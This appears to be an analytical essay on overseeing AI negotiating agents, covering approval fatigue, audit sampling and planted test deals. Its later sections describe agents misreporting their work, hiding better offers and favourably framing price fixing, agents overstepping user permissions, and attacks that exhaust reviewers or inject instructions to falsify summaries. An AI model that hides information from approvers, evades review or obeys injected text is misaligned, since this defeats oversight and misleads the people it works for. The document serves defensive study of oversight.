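Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People could still tell targets from harmless items about as well, but they needed more evidence before reporting a target. Telling them after each case whether they were right made this shift larger, probably because there was nearly always no target. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, so the true effect may be weaker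 than the average. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention.

Making people look harder has mostly failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list measures that didn't work, including a forced delay before answering, video recording of the searchers, and live feedback on which parts of the image they hadn't yet looked at. Making a manager wait five seconds before clicking "approve" probably won't help much either.

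Reviewers also tend to monitor an automated system less closely when it has worked well so far, which is called automation complacency. Reid and colleagues write that reviewers first trust automated output too much, then approve by reflex as requests pile up, and eventually lose the skill to judge the work. They warn that this can be under way long before any failure gets through. A manager may therefore be less likely to catch a problem after an agent has done well for six months than on the first day.

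The visual experiments are good evidence that rarity harms detection, but we can't use them to estimate a miss rate for negotiations because a bad deal, unlike a gun in a scan, doesn't have a recognisable shape.

### Approving without reviewing

An experiment in Anthropic's report on auto mode more closely resembles an agent asking a person for approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

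The human reviewers rejected only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%. The reviewers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the outcome than someone selling their own bicycle would. On the other hand, the commands were obviously dangerous, while it isn't obvious when a bicycle sells for $60 less than it could have.

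In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but together with the experiment it suggests that many users no longer read the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. But when Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan may contain more to disagree with, but the difference is still some reason to expect principals to pay closer attention to a negotiating plan than to a series of price requests.

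Agents can overstep even when users write their own rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people decided in advance what an agent could always do, never do or do only after asking. Under these policies, agents still took 148 actions that went beyond the user's task. Users had approved 133 of them when the agent asked.

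Sometimes an approval request doesn't give the user enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both. A message that reads "Approve $450?" similarly leaves out how quickly the agent lowered its price, what it told the buyer, and whether anyone else replied to the listing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an effective approver has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions, and that current interfaces don't support this much mental work.

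Even careful experts may adopt the agent's preference. In a trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The experimenters chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. With at least two options to choose from, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it no more than about half the time.

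When an agent selling a bicycle writes "I recommend accepting $450" to the seller, the agent may be making the decision even though the records credit it to the seller. The agent could instead ask an open question, such as what the bicycle is worth to the seller today, and give its view only after the seller answers. Amazon's Bedrock Agents already separate simple confirmation from a mode in which the human changes the details or adds information before the agent acts, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

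### What a clean audit proves

A firm can also examine deals that the agent didn't escalate. If it chooses them at random from the complete record after they have closed, the agent's judgement doesn't affect which deals a person sees.

Suppose the manager reads 60 of the 990 unescalated sales and finds no breach of the mandate. If the true breach rate were *p*, the chance of 60 clean deals in a row would be (1 − *p*)^60. For a rate of 5% this is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The highest rate that the audit can't rule out at 95% confidence is

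1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

So even if the manager audits 60 deals and finds no breaches, nearly 50 of the 990 sales could still contain one. When a sample is clean, the upper limit on the breach rate is roughly three divided by the number of deals sampled, so the manager needs about 300 clean deals to lower it to 1%. If the manager finds one breach among the 60, the limit rises to nearly 8%.

This calculation assumes that the manager notices every breach. If the manager notices only half, 60 clean audits are compatible with a breach rate of almost 10%. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the same audits are compatible with a breach rate of 36%. An auditor who has time to read whole transcripts should do much better than someone clicking through prompts during other work, but the firm has to measure the auditor's catch rate to confirm this.

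Random audits are also unlikely to detect the $3 loss, because when prices vary by $40, the average of 60 sales is accurate only to within about $10.

Many firms will care more about some deals than others. Suppose 900 of the sales are worth $200 each and 90 are worth $5,000. A simple random sample of 60 would include only five or six of the large ones. If the manager samples in proportion to value, about 43 of the 60 will be large and 17 small. A large sale then has about a 48% chance of selection and a small one about 2%, so to estimate the overall breach rate, the manager should count a breach in a large sale as about two breaches and one in a small sale as about 53. The manager learns less about small sales this way, since 17 clean audits are compatible with a breach rate of 16%. Every sale should keep some chance of selection, because otherwise a dishonest provider would know which sales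 are never audited.

### Finding the better deal that didn't happen

A transcript can show that an agent disclosed its limit, but usually not whether another agent would have got $530. Baronchelli (2026) makes this point in *Who governs the swarm?* about the people in Project Deal who had the weaker model and didn't notice: "They had no way of seeing the deal they might have got."

A firm can estimate that deal by re-running the negotiation. It gives the same brief to a different agent, has both agents bargain several times with the same simulated buyer, and compares the prices. This takes computing time but little human attention. It also removes most of the variation between buyers, because both agents are selling the same bicycle to the same buyer. If the difference between the two agents varies by $10 from sale to sale, about 43 comparisons are enough to estimate the average difference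 to within $3. If it varies by $40, the firm needs about 680.

A simulated buyer may be easier or harder to persuade than the real one, so the result is a better measure of the difference between the two agents than of the price the real buyer would have paid. The second agent should also run on a different model, because two copies of the same model may both concede too fast, and their similar results would then look like confirmation.

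Recent market prices are a cheaper benchmark. A firm can compare each sale with what others got for the same model in the same condition, and investigate if its agent averages $15 less. This works well for phones and common spare parts, but badly for a one-off contract or a collector's bicycle. It also fails when prices are distorted across the whole market, for instance when sellers' agents collude and a buyer compares one inflated price with another.

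A monthly summary can show patterns that no single deal reveals. If 300 of the 990 sales closed between $500 and $505, buyers have probably learned the auto-accept threshold. The summary could also report how often the agent accepted the first offer, how quickly it lowered its price, and whether its results differ between buyers who pay the marketplace a fee and those who don't. Software should compile the summary from the original records. It should also be short, because *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier.

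### Planting bad deals on purpose

Airports in many countries test their security screeners by inserting images of fake guns and explosives into X-rays of real bags. The screener learns immediately that the threat was a test, and the airport gets a record of how each one performs. A firm can test a manager the same way by adding made-up bad deals to the manager's queue, as long as approving one has no effect.

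Planting known breaches in an audit sample helps measure how much a reviewer misses. If the manager catches 12 of 20 planted breaches, the catch rate is about 60%, so finding three real breaches suggests that the sample contained about five real ones.

Planted problems may also make reviewers better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. When 50 trials with a T were added throughout the task and the T was pointed out afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. Later experiments suggested that the added trials helped by making targets seem more common. This also explains how feedback can help here and hurt in Caruso's data. People learn not to expect a problem when feedback keeps confirming that nothing was wrong, but planted problems lead them to expect one.

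The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. Practice finding Ts did little to help people find Os. A manager who has seen only planted sales below the limit may still miss a leaked limit or a promise of free delivery. The planted deals therefore have to cover each kind of breach the firm worries about. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A firm might do as well to have a second person review its largest contracts, although studies also disagree on how much that helps.

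If the firm already uses test buyers to measure its agent's bias, the same tests can show whether the agent asks when it should.

### Dividing a reviewer's time

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, found that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a human. "Meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what they are doing, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions.

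Few firms are in Anthropic's position yet, since it is an AI company that uses agents for nearly everything. But when 80% of a session is spent waiting, there is pressure to stop asking, because an agent that never had to wait would finish the same session in a fifth of the time.

Suppose the manager has ten hours a month to oversee the agent's 1,000 sales. Answering a question takes three minutes and auditing a deal takes ten. Last month's ten questions took half an hour, which leaves time for 57 audits. A manager who treats so few questions as a reason to do something else gives up their main benefit, which is the time to audit more deals.

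The firm could also tell the agent to ask more often. Suppose asking about the most doubtful deal is worth $30, and asking about each further deal is worth 2% less than the one before. Suppose also that there is an even chance the agent has a fault that affects 5% of its deals and will cost $3,000 if nobody finds it. Auditing *n* deals finds the fault with probability 1 − 0.95^*n*, so the audits are worth $1,500 × (1 − 0.95^*n*) on average. The table shows four ways to spend the ten hours.

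| Questions | Audits | Gain from questions | Gain from audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | $274 | $1,419 | $1,694 |
| 100 | 30 | $1,301 | $1,178 | $2,479 |
| 160 | 12 | $1,441 | $689 | $2,130 |
| 200 | 0 | $1,474 | $0 | $1,474 |

An even split of the time is close to the best choice here, and spending all of it on questions is the worst of the four. The figures are invented, but the general rule is that the manager should move time from one activity to the other until the last minute spent on each is worth the same. A new agent or a change of model raises the chance of an undiscovered fault, so the manager should then do more audits. If a few unusual contracts make up most of the risk, the manager should spend more of the time on questions.

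The table is based on the assumption that the hundredth answer is as careful as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption in a simulation of a reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With *C* at 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th on.

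Turan ran this on 125 actions, most of them hard to judge. With *C* at 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. With *C* at 50, the best escalation rate was 72%. No human took part, and, as Turan acknowledges, an optimum below 100% follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. The results also don't justify an escalation rate of 1%. The best rates were high because the software that decided what to escalate was bad at recognising danger, much as a negotiating agent may be bad at recognising a poor deal.

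A counterparty can also exploit a tired reviewer. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of the harmless actions, the malicious one was approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. A buyer could similarly send dozens of slightly odd offers before the one that matters. A daily cap on how many questions one counterparty can trigger would limit this, if the agent refuses that counterparty's further offers once it is reached instead of accepting them.

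### When the agent misreports

If an agent hides a second buyer's better offer when it asks for approval, the record will show that a human approved a bad sale. If the manager later audits the sale by reading the agent's own summary, the summary will leave out the second buyer too. Because it matches the approval request, the manager will be more confident in the sale than before the audit.

Suppose 5% of the firm's sales contain a breach and the agent's summaries hide four in five of those breaches, so only 1% of the summaries mention a problem. An audit of 60 summaries would find no breach 55% of the time, compared with 4.6% if an equally attentive reader audited the original messages. Reading more summaries helps very little, because they leave out most of the breaches.

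The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. It might lose track of the second buyer in a long conversation, or describe its actions in the most favorable terms, as when Claude Fable 5 considered presenting price fixing as "market stabilization". A counterparty can also cause the false report. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries, which people tend to accept because they come from an automated system. For a negotiating agent, the attack could be a hidden instruction to describe a two-year contract as a trial.

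The firm should keep a record that the agent can't edit. The marketplace or mail server can store every message and offer as it arrives, and the software that asks for approval can attach the highest open offer and the latest exchange. Auditors should compare this record with the agent's account. A false statement matters even in a sale that went well, because the manager relies on the same agent's account of other sales.

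The firm should block the agent from unlogged channels, because even a complete record of one channel misses conversations on another. The firm can also ask a random sample of buyers what the agent offered and promised them. Most buyers have no reason to hide a promise of Friday delivery, though those who benefited from a side deal may be motivated to lie.
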